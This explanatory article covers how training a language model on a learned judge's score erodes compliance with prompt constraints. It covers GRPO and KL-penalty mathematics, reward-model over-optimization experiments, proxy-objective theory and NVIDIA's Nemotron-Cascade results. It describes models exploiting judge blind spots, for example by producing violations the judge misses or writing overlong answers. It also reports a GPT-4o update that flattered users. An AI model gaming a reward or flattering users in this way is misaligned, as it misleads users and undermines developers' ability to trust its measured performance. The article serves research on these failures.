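# Erosion of instruction following when models optimize a learned judge's score

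## Training on a judge's score and measuring instruction following

Developers often finish training a language model by scoring its answers with a second trained model, called a learned judge, and adjusting the first model to make high-scoring answers more likely. Erosion of instruction following is a side effect in which the judge's scores rise while the first model gets worse at following a prompt's requirements for the answer, such as its length, its format or what it must leave out. Most of the published evidence comes from models with downloadable weights and 3 to 30 billion parameters, which researchers trained in 2025 and 2026. Much larger commercial systems may behave differently.

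The prompt "summarize this report in under 100 words, no bullet points" names a task and sets two constraints. The constraints are verifiable, meaning that a short program can check them by counting words and looking for bullet marks. No short program can check whether the summary is accurate or picks out the right points, and developers use learned judges largely to assess qualities like these.

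### From pretraining to reinforcement learning

A model learns to handle such a prompt in stages. In pretraining, it learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across a very large body of text. The resulting base model continues a prompt but does not reliably answer it. For example, it might continue "What is the capital of France?" by asking for the capitals of Germany and Italy (Lambert, 2026, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*).

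Supervised fine-tuning keeps the same prediction objective but trains the model on prompts paired with good answers. Only the answer tokens count toward the loss. At this stage the model learns to respond to a request and then stop, and it acquires much of its ability to follow instructions.

The next stage is reinforcement learning. The model writes its own answers, a judge or a program scores them, and the training algorithm adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. The model being trained is called the policy, and the model before this round of training is called the starting model.

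OpenAI's InstructGPT set the pattern for this kind of training in 2022. By Lambert's account, its developers used about 10,000 examples for supervised fine-tuning, comparisons on 33,000 prompts to train the judge, and 31,000 prompts for reinforcement learning. Later recipes have more stages. In *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), Wang, Lee and colleagues at NVIDIA put base models of 8 and 14 billion parameters through two rounds of supervised fine-tuning, followed by separate reinforcement learning stages for human preferences, strict instruction following, mathematics, programming and software engineering. In a sequence like this, the stage that optimizes a judge's score acts on a model that can already obey a word limit.

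### How a judge learns to score

The most common learned judge is a reward model, which outputs a single number for a prompt and an answer. Its training data are comparisons: someone reads two answers to the same prompt and marks the better one. The Bradley-Terry model, a standard statistical model of pairwise choice, turns these marks into scores. It assumes that each answer has a hidden score r and that the probability of preferring A to B depends only on the difference:

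P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z))

Here σ is the logistic function. Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, a one-point lead gives 0.73, and a two-point lead gives 0.88. Adding the same constant to every score leaves these probabilities unchanged, so a score of 7 has meaning only relative to other scores.

Developers build the reward model by adding a small layer to a language model. The layer converts the model's internal state at the last token into one number, the score r. They train the model to minimize −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)) over the comparisons. The loss is 0.13 for a pair ranked correctly by two points and 2.13 for a pair ranked wrongly by two points, so training mostly corrects the misranked pairs.

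Each comparison records which answer won, but not why. If an annotator prefers a 90-word summary to a 150-word one under the example prompt, the reason may be that it was shorter or that it was more accurate. The reward model can separate these explanations only by learning patterns across many pairs.

A language model can also judge without any such training. It reads grading instructions, the prompt and one or more answers, then writes a verdict. Lambert reproduces the instructions from MT-Bench, an early chat benchmark, which direct the judge to weigh helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail, and to pick the assistant that better follows the user's instructions and answers the question. In other versions, the judge gives a grade from 1 to 10. Developers can change what such a judge looks for by editing its instructions, whereas changing a reward model requires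 new comparisons. But Lambert reports that language models tend to score lower than dedicated reward models on tests of judging accuracy.

Neither kind of judge contains a word counter. Either may give a lower score to a summary that exceeds the word limit, but only to the extent that its training or grading instructions lead it to.

### One step of GRPO

Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, is a widely used algorithm for turning scores into weight updates. The developers of DeepSeekMath, a mathematical language model, introduced it. It samples several answers to the same prompt and compares each with the others in its group. Suppose the policy writes four summaries for the example prompt and a judge scores them as follows (the scores are invented):

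| Answer | Score | Score minus mean | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95 words, plain prose | 7 | +3 | +1.34 |
| 120 words, plain prose | 5 | +1 | +0.45 |
| 80 words, in bullet points | 3 | −1 | −0.45 |
| 40 words, plain prose, vague | 1 | −3 | −1.34 |

The mean score is 4. Subtracting it from each score gives the third column, and dividing that column by the group's standard deviation, 2.24, gives the advantage. The algorithm then raises the probability of every token in the answers with positive advantages and lowers it in the others, in proportion to the advantage. To keep each step small, it stops moving a token's probability further once the ratio of the new probability to the old one passes a preset limit.

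The constraints affect this calculation only through the score. The 120-word answer breaks the word limit but becomes more likely because its score is above the group's average. The vague 40-word answer obeys both constraints but becomes less likely.

Dividing by the standard deviation also lets a small difference in a judge's scores drive as strong an update as a large one. If the four scores had been 4.7, 4.5, 4.3 and 4.1, the advantages would have been the same. Lambert describes a related bias toward questions whose sampled answers are nearly all right or nearly all wrong, and a variant of GRPO that removes this bias by dropping the division. However, this variant gives less weight to hard questions on which only one sample succeeded.

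### The KL penalty

Repeated over thousands of steps, these updates can carry the policy a long way from where it began. The usual measure of that movement is the KL divergence, which compares two probability distributions. For the policy π and the starting model π₀ it is

KL(π ‖ π₀) = average of [log π(y) − log π₀(y)] over answers y that the policy writes

With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. The divergence is zero when the two models give every answer the same probability. It grows fastest when the policy often writes answers that the starting model would rarely write. Small shifts add up over the length of an answer. If the policy gives each of 100 tokens 1.05 times the probability that the starting model does, that answer contributes about 4.9 nats to the average.

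Training usually aims at a high score and a small divergence together:

maximize: expected score − β × KL(π ‖ π₀)

The second term is the KL penalty, whose weight β is chosen by the developer. At β = 0.1, the 100-token answer above would need a judge score about half a point higher to offset the penalty for its 4.9 nats. A larger β keeps the policy closer to the starting model, while a smaller one lets it move further away to raise its score. Standard GRPO adds the penalty directly to the training loss instead of subtracting it from each answer's score.

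### Checking constraints by program

Researchers can measure instruction following without a judge. Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models*, argued that grading by a model is only as reliable as the grader, and that human grading is slow, expensive and hard to reproduce. Their benchmark, IFEval, has 541 prompts, each with one or more instructions that a simple deterministic program can verify. The 25 types of instruction include a maximum word count, an exact number of bullet points, a list of forbidden words and a ban on commas. The ban on bullet points in the example prompt is not one of the 25, but a program could check it just as easily.

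IFEval produces several scores from the same answers. Instruction-level accuracy is the share of individual instructions that the model followed. Prompt-level accuracy is the share of prompts for which it followed every instruction. On the example prompt, an 80-word summary in bullet points would score 50% at the instruction level and 0% at the prompt level. In late 2023, Zhou and colleagues measured GPT-4's accuracy at 83.6% by instruction and 76.9% by prompt.

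Both figures are strict, so the program checks the answer exactly as the model wrote it. A loose version also accepts an answer if it passes after the program removes asterisks, the first line or the last line. Suppose the limit is 100 words and the model writes a 97-word summary under the opening line "Sure, here it is:". The whole response has 101 words, so it fails the strict check but passes the loose one. Zhou and colleagues warned that the loose version can wrongly pass answers this way when the instruction is a word count, and they offered it as a complement to the strict score. Strict prompt-level accuracy is therefore the most demanding of the four combinations.

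By 2025 IFEval had become too easy to separate good models, and even some models with only 2 billion parameters scored above 80%. In *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025) suspected that developers had trained their models heavily on the few kinds of constraint it tests. They built IFBench from 58 new constraints and attached most of these to real user prompts that had not been public. One constraint requires two statements for every question, and another requires every Nth word to be in French. Leading models of the time, including Claude 4 Sonnet, scored below 50% on its 300 prompts. A high IFEval score can reflect practice on familiar constraints, and IFBench better indicates whether the skill extends to new ones.

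Neither benchmark checks whether the response does the task. For the example prompt, a program that counts words and looks for bullet marks would pass any 90 words of prose, even on an unrelated topic.

### Judging overall quality

ArenaHard measures what those programs leave out. Li, Chiang and colleagues (*From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*, 2024) selected its 500 prompts from 200,000 that users had typed into Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from anonymous models. Most of the selected prompts pose technical problems. A judge model, GPT-4-Turbo in the original version, writes its own answer, then compares the tested model's answer with a fixed baseline model's on a five-step scale from significantly better to significantly worse. It makes this comparison twice for each prompt, with the order of the answers reversed, because judges can favor a position.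 The resulting score is the tested model's win rate against the baseline.

The judge is told to look for answers that are helpful, relevant and concise, and to count following the user's instructions as part of being helpful. Good content can therefore outweigh a broken constraint in the judge's score, but IFEval counts a broken constraint as a failure however good the rest of the answer is.

Style also affects the judge's score. Li and colleagues ran the same 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model with different system prompts, which are instructions that precede the user's question. The model scored 44.5 with no special instructions, 53.5 when told to explain things in as much detail as possible, and 37.5 when told never to use markdown, the markup that produces headings, bold type and bullet points. After a statistical correction for length and markdown, the three scores were 41.7, 39.8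 and 39.9, so the detailed answers no longer had an advantage. Without the correction, the judge tended to reward the long and heavily formatted answers that the example prompt forbids. Li and colleagues did not test how the judge would score answers to a user who had asked for brevity.

Developers commonly report judge scores alongside instruction-following scores, and the two do not always rank models in the same order. In the results Wang and colleagues compiled, Qwen3 14B was far ahead of Nemotron-Nano 9B-v2 on ArenaHard (91.7 to 74.6), but slightly behind on IFEval (85.4 to 86.1) and further behind on IFBench (33.7 to 37.4).

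Training can also push the two measures in opposite directions within a single model. Pyatkin and colleagues used GRPO to reward Tülu 3, an open model with 8 billion parameters, for satisfying verifiable constraints, which a program checked. Its IFEval score rose from 81.1 to 92.2, while its score on AlpacaEval 2, another benchmark in which a model judges open-ended answers, fell from 33.5 to 21.3. GPT-4.1 also gave higher marks to the answers from before this training, but it graded them against prompts with the constraints removed, so it could not reward answers for obeying them. This result is the reverse of erosion of instruction following, in which training on a judge's score lowers compliance.

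The two measures can also improve together. At an earlier stage of the same model's training, its developers tuned it directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. During that stage, its score rose from 12.4 to 33.5 on AlpacaEval 2 and from 72.8 to 81.1 on IFEval.

The model scored 72.8 after supervised fine-tuning, before any training on preferences, so it already obeyed many constraints. A judge's score does not normally reward breaking a word limit for its own sake, and the KL penalty pulls the policy back toward the starting model, which often kept to such limits. It is therefore not obvious why training on a judge's score would make the model follow instructions less well.

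## How optimizing a score changes behavior it does not measure

Optimizing a judge's score can change how often a model obeys a constraint the judge never checks. Part of this change comes from the training objective, which has one optimal policy for any set of scores and any KL penalty. That policy's formula gives the rate at which it obeys the constraint. The rest comes from the network, which uses the same weights to answer every prompt, so training on one prompt can change its answers to others.

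### The ideal policy under a KL penalty

Take a single prompt and write s(y) for the judge's score for answer y. With π₀ again the starting model and β the weight of the KL penalty, the policy that does best on the training goal is

π\*(y) = π₀(y) × exp(s(y) / β) / Z

where Z is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. The proof, which *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) sets out in a few lines, starts by solving this formula for the score: s(y) = β log(π\*(y) / π₀(y)) + β log Z. Substituting that into the training goal gives

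expected score − β × KL(π ‖ π₀) = β log Z − β × KL(π ‖ π\*)

The term β log Z does not depend on the policy. The remaining KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when π equals π\*, so π\* is the unique best policy.

Control theorists derived this exponential form in the 2000s, and language-model researchers largely rediscovered it, according to *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026). Korbak, Perez and Buckley, in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022), interpret the starting model as a prior belief and exp(s(y)/β) as evidence that updates it. At β = 0.5, one extra point of score multiplies an answer's probability relative to other answers by 7.4. If two answers have equal scores, the ideal policy keeps the ratio of their probabilities from the starting model.

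To see what happens to a constraint, divide the answers into those that obey it and those that violate it. Adding up π\* over each group and dividing one total by the other removes Z:

odds of obeying after training = odds before × (average of exp(s/β) over obeying answers) / (average of exp(s/β) over violating answers)

Both averages are over answers that the starting model writes. Their ratio multiplies the odds of compliance, so compliance rises if the ratio is above 1 and falls if it is below 1.

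### Three cases from the same starting point

Suppose β is 0.5 and the starting model obeys a word limit 66% of the time, so its odds of obeying are 0.66/0.34, or about 1.94. The scores below are invented for illustration.

| Scores | Multiplier | Compliance after training |
|---|---|---|
| (a) Unrelated to compliance | 1 | 66% |
| (b) Obeying answers score 0.5 lower | exp(−1) = 0.37 | 42% |
| (c) Obeying answers all score 0; violating answers score +1 or −1 equally often | 1 / 3.76 = 0.27 | 34% |

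In case (b), the judge might give higher scores to detailed answers, and answers within the limit have less detail. The loss of compliance is large for such a small difference in score, and it requires little change to the model. If the half point is the only difference in scores, the ideal policy is 0.12 nats from the starting model. By the same formula, compliance would rise to 84% if compliant answers scored 0.5 higher, so training on a judge's score can also improve instruction following.

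Case (c) is less intuitive, because the two groups have the same average score. A word limit leaves little room to be extremely thorough, and perhaps less room to ramble. Answers over the limit therefore vary more in score, and training favors the best of them. At the start, 17% of all answers break the limit and score +1, and another 17% break it and score −1. In the ideal policy, these shares are 65% and 1%. The average score rises from 0 to 0.64, almost entirely because the policy has moved to long answers that the judge scores highly.

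If the scores in each group follow a normal distribution, the two effects separate exactly:

log of the multiplier = (difference in means) / β + (difference in variances) / (2β²)

Each difference is the value for obeying answers minus the value for violating answers. The effect of unequal spread grows with the square of 1/β, so it matters most when the penalty is weak:

| β | Compliance in case (b) | Compliance in case (c) |
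|---|---|---|
| 2 | 60% | 63% |
| 1 | 54% | 56% |
| 0.5 | 42% | 34% |
| 0.25 | 21% | 7% |

*A Theoretical Lens for RL-Tuned Language Models via Energy-Based Models* (Tan and Hong, 2025) derives an approximation that explains the slow start in case (c). When 1/β rises slightly, the average of any property of the answers changes by about that rise times the property's covariance with the score. For compliance, the covariance is p(1 − p) times the difference in mean score between the two groups, where p is the current compliance rate. In case (c), this covariance is zero at first. As the low-scoring violations disappear, the average score of the remaining violations rises, reaching 0.76 at β = 1, and compliance then drops quickly. A developer who checked compliance only under light optimization would see little sign of this drop.

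### Training time in place of a penalty

Some training runs use no KL penalty. The formula still applies to an idealized version of them that uses natural-gradient updates, with the length of training taking the place of the penalty. In these updates, the size of a step is how much it changes the policy's probabilities rather than the network's weights.

Tan and Hong solve for the path that this update follows when the steps are infinitely small. After training time t, which is the total of the step sizes so far, the policy is proportional to π₀(y) × exp(k × s(y)), where

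k = (1 − exp(−βt)) / β

With a penalty, k starts at zero and approaches 1/β, so the policy approaches π\*. As the penalty weight β shrinks to zero, k approaches t. Training for time t without a penalty therefore produces exactly the policy that is optimal for a penalty of weight 1/t. *Optimal Rates of Convergence for Entropy Regularization in Discounted Markov Decision Processes* (Müller and Cayci, 2024) proves the same equivalence for a broad class of sequential decision problems.

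The table above thus also describes a single run without a penalty, at times 0.5, 1, 2 and 4. In case (c), compliance would fall from 66% to 63%, 56%, 34% and 7%. Müller and Cayci also show that such a run converges to the policy closest to the starting model among all policies with the highest possible score. Compliance at the end of the run therefore depends only on whether the top-scoring answers obey the constraint.

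GRPO only approximates this process because it samples a few answers per prompt, rescales their scores within each group, and adjusts weights that many prompts share. The formula therefore predicts the direction of a change better than its size.

### Score conflict, judge error and spillover

Compliance can fall in three ways. The first is score conflict, where answers that break an instruction tend to score higher than answers that obey it. Case (b) is the simple form, and case (c) is subtler because violations have the advantage only among the highest scores.

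Length is the most familiar source of score conflict. In the lecture *Over-Optimization and RLHF's Bad Reputation*, Lambert notes that average users prefer longer, more complete answers, and calls length the surface feature that training rewards most and over-optimizes most easily. A judge that has learned this preference may be right about most prompts, but its score conflicts with the instruction when a user asks for a short answer.

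Judge error is different because the judge is supposed to check the instruction but credits answers that break it. Suppose a judge detects half of all violations and takes one point off each one it detects. If the missed violations score the same as compliant answers, compliance still rises from 66% to 77% at β = 0.5. If they instead score half a point more than compliant answers, because the extra words add detail, compliance falls from 66% to 58%, even though violations still score lower on average.

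Training also changes which violations remain. In this example the judge detects half of the starting model's violations but only about 5% of the trained policy's, because the policy has learned to produce the kind the judge misses. An accuracy test on the starting model's answers would therefore make the judge look more reliable than it is during training.

The formula applies to score conflict and judge error in the same way, because both act through the scores of competing answers to one prompt. They differ in what the developer intended the score to measure. In a score conflict, the judge may be measuring exactly what the developer asked for, and the score needs another component. In judge error, the score already has that component, but it does not work well enough.

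Spillover is a change in behavior that the score does not reward. It happens because updating the network's weights affects several behaviors at once. The formula for the ideal policy leaves out this effect, because the policy for each prompt depends only on the starting model's answers to that prompt and their scores. Tan and Hong find that the policy for each prompt also evolves separately under the natural-gradient update. If prompts were independent in this way, training on prompts without word limits would not change compliance with word limits.

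A real network cannot store a separate set of probabilities for each prompt. The weights that lengthen its answer to "explain photosynthesis" also help produce its answer to "explain photosynthesis in 50 words". Training on the first prompt can therefore lengthen answers to the second, even though no judge scored an answer to it. Spillover can also occur on a training prompt whose scores are unrelated to compliance, as in case (a).

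Developers could test for this before training by sampling answers from the starting model, scoring them with the judge, checking the constraint with a program and calculating the multiplier. If the multiplier was 1 or higher but compliance on the same prompts later fell, spillover would be the likely explanation. The test is less reliable at small β, where a few very high scores dominate the averages and a modest sample may contain none of them.

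### Objectives that leave out something valued

The calculation so far takes the scores as given. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021), first presented at the NeurIPS conference in 2020, examines more generally what happens when an objective omits something that people value.

Their model describes the world by L attributes, and a person wants more of each. The attributes share a resource limit, so beyond some point more of one means less of another. A machine receives a proxy objective that increases with some of the attributes and does not depend on the rest. The machine raises the proxy step by step until its value reaches the maximum or gets arbitrarily close to it.

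They first prove that if this process settles at some point, every omitted attribute ends at its minimum. Otherwise the machine could give up a little more of an omitted attribute and use the freed resources to raise the proxy. Their second theorem gives the condition under which the person's total utility eventually falls below any chosen level, whichever attributes the proxy includes. Roughly, moving the world far enough in any direction must make it either impossible or undesirable, and at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall very low. Diminishing returns on each attribute are enough to meet this condition, given some further conditions on the form of utility and cost.

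Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate their model with a system that recommends content. Utility is the sum of advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity and community well-being, and the squares of the four can total at most 100. The best allocation gives each attribute 5, for a utility of 20. If the proxy counts only revenue and engagement, and no attribute can go below zero, the system ends with about 7.1 for each of those two and zero for the others, for a utility of 14.1. In their simulation, utility rises at first, levels off and then falls, whichever two attributes the proxy includes.

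If obeying a word limit is an omitted attribute, the first theorem predicts that training will eventually destroy it, but several of the theorem's assumptions may fail for language models. Some constraints hardly compete with quality. For example, an answer can usually avoid commas without becoming less accurate, which is closer to case (a). Judges, including the one in ArenaHard, also usually give some weight to following instructions. Training normally ends, or a KL penalty keeps the policy from changing further, long before the score reaches its maximum. Compliance also cannot fall below 0%, so the harm is limited.

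In the published NeurIPS reviews of *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020), one reviewer objected that the results depend heavily on the assumptions of strict increase and that the setting was too restricted to apply directly to real reinforcement learning problems. Another questioned whether a list of numbers can capture human preferences at all. The theorems are sound, but they assume that omitted attributes compete with the proxy and that optimization never stops. Measurement is needed to tell whether a particular constraint competes with a particular judge's score.

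Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also propose two solutions. The first is for the machine to hold every omitted attribute fixed. If it could, any gain on a suitably chosen proxy would also be a gain in true utility. A KL penalty is much weaker, because it limits the total change in the policy but doesn't protect any particular attribute. As case (b) showed, a change of 0.12 nats can be enough to lower compliance by 24 percentage points. The second solution is for people to revise the proxy regularly so that it always includes the attributes that matter most at that moment. One reviewer pointed out that this seems to require knowing the true utility function, in which case the machine could optimize that function directly.

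OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o resembles the model in one respect. Its training reward included users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. By Lambert's account, these ratings outweighed the main rewards, and GPT-4o began to endorse almost anything users told it. The update scored well on benchmarks and test users preferred it, but no evaluation before release measured flattery. OpenAI withdrew the update three days after releasing it.

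### Measuring over-optimization with a stand-in for people

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) ran the founding experiment on this subject in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They wanted to know how far a developer can optimize a policy for a judge's score before people start to like the results less. Collecting enough human ratings would have cost too much, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people.

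The gold model compared 100,000 pairs of answers. Gao and colleagues used 90% of these comparisons to train smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, and kept the rest for testing. They then optimized GPT-3 policies, mostly with 1.2 billion parameters, against the proxies. Some experiments used PPO, an older reinforcement learning algorithm related to GRPO, and others used best-of-n sampling, which draws n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. The gold model scored the results but was not used during optimization.

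The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell. For reinforcement learning, this curve fitted the gold score's gain over the starting model:

gain = d × (α − β log d), where d = √KL(π ‖ π₀)

Here α and β are fitted constants, and this β is not the weight of the KL penalty. The gain peaks where its slope is zero, at log d = α/β − 1. It returns to zero at log d = α/β, where the KL divergence is e², or about 7.4, times its value at the peak. Gao and colleagues found that α was nearly the same for proxies of all sizes, while β was smaller for larger proxies. With a larger judge, the gain therefore peaked higher and after more optimization. The size of the policy mattered less. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from training than a smaller one but peaked at almost the same divergence.

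One riddle from the best-of-n experiments shows how a proxy with only 12 million parameters can go wrong. The riddle asked what is full of holes but still holds water. Out of 10 answers from the policy, the proxy scored "A sponge" highest, at 0.23, and the gold model gave it 0.48. Out of 100 answers, the proxy's top score went to one about a tornado full of sharp debris, which it scored at 0.90 and the gold model at −0.34.

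Gao and colleagues attribute most of the decline to answers unlike those in the proxy's training data. For instance, if longer answers were always better in that data, a proxy may keep rewarding length past the point where it helps. Random noise in the proxy cannot explain the decline. They show that if the proxy score is the gold score plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed, a higher proxy score still predicts a higher gold score, though the gain is smaller than it appears.

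Gao and colleagues also tested a KL penalty. It raised the proxy score that the policy reached at a given divergence, but did not measurably improve the gold score at that divergence. Its effect on the gold score was like that of stopping training early, as the idealized update predicts. Under that update, runs with and without a penalty follow the same path, and the penalty only determines where they end. Gao and colleagues warned that this result could depend heavily on their training settings, and in later experiments on forgetting, the penalty's effects were more varied.

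The gold model gave one overall score, so the experiment did not measure instruction following separately. The closest evidence is in a footnote, where Gao and colleagues report that in other experiments with the same setup, optimized policies wrote very long answers even when a short one would have been better.

### How much optimization the judge's data can support

Gao and colleagues found that more training data for the proxy gave better gold scores, but they could not find a clean rule for how much better. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, supply one. If a developer trains the judge on M comparisons and allows the policy a KL divergence of K nats, the achievable gain grows roughly as

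√min(log M, K)

They argue that the number of comparisons limits what anyone can learn, since M comparisons involve at most 2M answers and provide no information about the quality of any others. Even perfect use of the data can only pick the best of those answers, and the expected maximum of n normally distributed values grows only as √(2 log n). The KL divergence sets a second limit of the same form, and the lower of the two applies.

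The KL budget should therefore grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons used to train the judge. Doubling the data justifies at most about 0.7 nats of additional divergence, and 500 times as much data justifies at most about 6.2. A fixed budget allows too much divergence when the judge has little data and too little when it has a lot.

In the theoretical construction, the judge scores each answer at its expected gold score given the comparisons, so the gain reaches a ceiling and further optimization does no harm on average. The decline in gold score that Gao and colleagues observed requires a judge that is systematically wrong about the answers it ranks highest.

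Aouad and colleagues tested the rule with a gold reward model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. They trained the proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest proxy, √log M explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak gold score, compared with 99.0% for log M, 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. When the comparisons contained noise, log M did slightly better than √log M. When the labels were noiseless, the advantage of √log M was clearer for the two larger proxies. The evidence for slow, logarithmic growth is therefore stronger than the evidence for the square root.

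These tests selected or reweighted answers from a fixed model, and Aouad and colleagues leave policy training to future work. Since no policy weights changed, the tests could not have revealed any spillover.

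## Nemotron-Cascade: a reward model raised chat quality and cut constraint compliance

In NVIDIA's December 2025 report on its Nemotron-Cascade models, Wang and colleagues measured instruction following separately, which the over-optimization experiments did not do. They tested the models after every stage of reinforcement learning. The first stage trained the models on a judge's score, so its effects are not mixed with those of any other reward.

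Nemotron-Cascade describes three models built from the Qwen3 base models. Two, with 8 and 14 billion parameters (8B and 14B), are thinking models, which write out a long chain of reasoning before each answer. The third is a "unified" 8B model that can either reason first or answer immediately, depending on a tag in the prompt.

### The judge and the training run

The judge was a reward model with 72 billion parameters. Wang and colleagues trained it for one pass over 82,000 preference pairs, using the Bradley-Terry loss. About 46,000 pairs came from HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3, two public collections of human comparisons. They made more pairs by rewriting prompts to ask for something slightly different. In these pairs, the rejected answer was a stronger model's response to the rewritten prompt, and the preferred answer was a weaker model's response to the original. Such pairs train a judge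 to give a lower score to a polished answer to the wrong question. The method does not specifically target word limits or formats.

The reward model picked the better answer 95% of the time on RewardBench, the usual benchmark for reward models. But Wang and colleagues found that the reward model with the highest RewardBench score did not always produce the best policy.

Wang and colleagues then trained each policy using GRPO with no KL penalty, for about 800 steps at 8B and 900 at 14B. The policy wrote eight answers to each prompt, and training was on-policy, so each update used only answers the current policy had just written. The prompts came from the judge's own training data, because unfamiliar prompts often made training unstable. They removed prompts about mathematics and competitive programming, subjects that later stages would cover using exact checks.

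The judge scored only the final answer, not the reasoning before it. The reward did not include checks for word count or format. Its only component besides the judge's score was a language penalty. If the prompt was entirely in English and the response contained text in another language, the response received the lowest score in the batch minus 10.

### Chat scores rose and IFEval fell

| Model | Benchmark | Before | After | Change |
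|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B thinking | ArenaHard | 71.7 | 89.9 | +18.2 |
| | IFEval | 66.3 | 45.5 | −20.8 |
| | IFBench | 23.2 | 23.9 | +0.7 |
| 8B unified | ArenaHard | 70.0 | 90.1 | +20.1 |
| | IFEval | 70.8 | 50.1 | −20.7 |
| | IFBench | 21.2 | 24.5 | +3.3 |
| 14B thinking | ArenaHard | 76.9 | 93.1 | +16.2 |
| | IFEval | 69.8 | 56.2 | −13.6 |
| | IFBench | 24.3 | 25.6 | +1.3 |

The last column gives the differences between the scores. For the 14B model, these do not match the changes that Wang and colleagues report (+19.2, −12.4 and +1.9).

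The IFEval figures are strict prompt-level accuracy, averaged over eight answers per prompt. The 8B thinking model broke at least one instruction on a third of the prompts before this stage and on more than half afterwards. With 541 prompts, the sampling error on each score is at most about 2 points, so chance cannot explain falls of 14 to 21 points. Training multiplied the odds of full compliance by 0.42, 0.41 and 0.56 in the three models, which is similar to the invented example in which violations scored half a point higher.

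Although constraint compliance fell, the models' scores on mathematics, science and general knowledge rose. Scores on LiveCodeBench v6, a set of programming contest problems, also rose by 9 to 11 points, even though the stage's training data had no such problems. Style does not appear to explain most of the gain in chat quality. In a separate comparison, a unified model from the same recipe scored 91.0 on ArenaHard, and 89.4 after a correction for length and markdown.

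### Why IFBench did not fall

IFBench scores, by contrast, rose by 0.7 and 1.3 points. These increases are too small to distinguish from no change, since the sampling error on 294 prompts can reach 2.5 points, but it is unclear why the scores did not fall.

Low starting scores are only part of the explanation. A score of 23% has less room to fall than one of 66%, but it could still have dropped noticeably. If training had multiplied the odds of passing an IFBench prompt by the same factors as on IFEval, the three IFBench scores would have dropped to about 11%, 10% and 15%.

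Testing mode does not explain the difference. Wang and colleagues tested the unified model on IFEval without thinking and on IFBench with thinking, so its two results are not directly comparable. But they tested the two thinking models in thinking mode on both benchmarks, and the same difference appeared.

Two other explanations are plausible but untested. Some ordinary answers may satisfy an unusual constraint by accident, and training would have little effect on those passes. If they made up most of the 23%, the score had little room to fall. The stage also improved reasoning, which may help with constraints that require careful counting and so offset losses on other constraints. Pass rates for each type of constraint would help separate these explanations, but Wang and colleagues report only the totals.

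### Prompt overlap or a conflicting judge

Wang and colleagues attribute the fall on IFEval primarily to overlap in meaning between their training prompts and IFEval's. They add that the judge gives higher scores for qualities that people like but that can conflict with strict constraints.

Overlap between the training prompts and IFEval's cannot by itself explain why the IFEval score fell. Training on similar prompts is more likely to affect the score, but it would have raised the score if the judge favored compliance on those prompts. For overlap to lower it, either the judge must have preferred violations, or the effects of training on similar prompts without constraints must have carried over to IFEval. IFBench is also evidence against overlap as the whole explanation, because its real user requests probably resemble general chat prompts at least as closely as IFEval's prompts do.

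A judge whose preferences conflict with the constraints would explain why compliance fell, but the most familiar conflict, a preference for long answers, does not fit this judge well. In an experiment with another policy, Wang and colleagues found that a 7B reward model made answers longer, while the 72B one kept their length much more stable. They also report that the judge stage made responses less verbose and shortened the reasoning on simple questions. The unified model lost just as much on IFEval when it answered without reasoning, so shorter reasoning, which might leave less room to check constraints, cannot be the general cause.

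The language penalty may also have contributed, though Wang and colleagues do not discuss this. One of IFEval's 25 instruction types asks for the whole answer in a specified language. If a training prompt written in English asked for an answer in another language, the penalty would have lowered the reward for complying. But a single instruction type could account for only a small part of the 21-point fall.

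Wang and colleagues then trained the models on mathematics, again with GRPO and no KL penalty, but with a program that checked the final answers. IFEval scores rose by 1 to 3 points, then fell by about the same amount after training on programming. These later stages serve as a partial control, showing that reinforcement learning without a KL penalty does not always erode instruction following. They do not favor either explanation, though, because the mathematics problems do not resemble IFEval's prompts and no learned judge scored the answers.

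Three further training runs from the same starting model would separate the causes. Each would change one thing about the original run:

| Change | If IFEval stays near 66 | If IFEval still falls to about 45 |
|---|---|---|
| Replace the training prompts that resemble IFEval's | The loss depends on overlap | The loss spreads from dissimilar prompts |
| Keep those prompts but delete their constraints | The judge's scores on constrained prompts cause the loss | The loss is spillover |
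| Keep the prompts but give the lowest score to any answer that breaks a checkable constraint | The judge's scores cause the loss, or rewarding compliance hides the spillover | Spillover outweighs the reward for compliance |

The second run would be the most informative. It would change the prompt "summarize this report in under 100 words" to "summarize this report", so the policy would still train on the task, but the judge would never score an answer that broke the limit.

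An option that needed less compute was to check for a conflict before training. The 72B judge would have scored the starting model's answers to IFEval prompts, and a conflict would have shown up as higher scores for answers that failed the prompts' constraints than for answers that met them.

### Restoring compliance with a gated reward

Wang and colleagues reversed the drop in constraint compliance with a second training stage, which rewarded answers for obeying verifiable constraints. They took about 40,000 prompts from an existing NVIDIA dataset, created 60,000 more by adding constraints to real user requests, and included the training data that Pyatkin and colleagues had released alongside IFBench. Training began with the kinds of constraint that IFEval tests and then moved on to less familiar ones. They dropped prompts on which every sampled answer passed or every answer failed, because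 GRPO learns only from differences in reward between answers to the same prompt.

Early Nemotron-Cascade experiments used the checker's verdict as the whole reward, and ArenaHard scores fell. The checker gives full marks to a poor summary that stays under the word limit, so the reward does nothing to preserve the summary's quality. Pyatkin and colleagues had seen the same trade-off between constraint compliance and chat quality.

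For the thinking models, the solution was to combine the two signals:

reward = 0 if the answer fails the constraint check

reward = 1 + σ(z) if it passes

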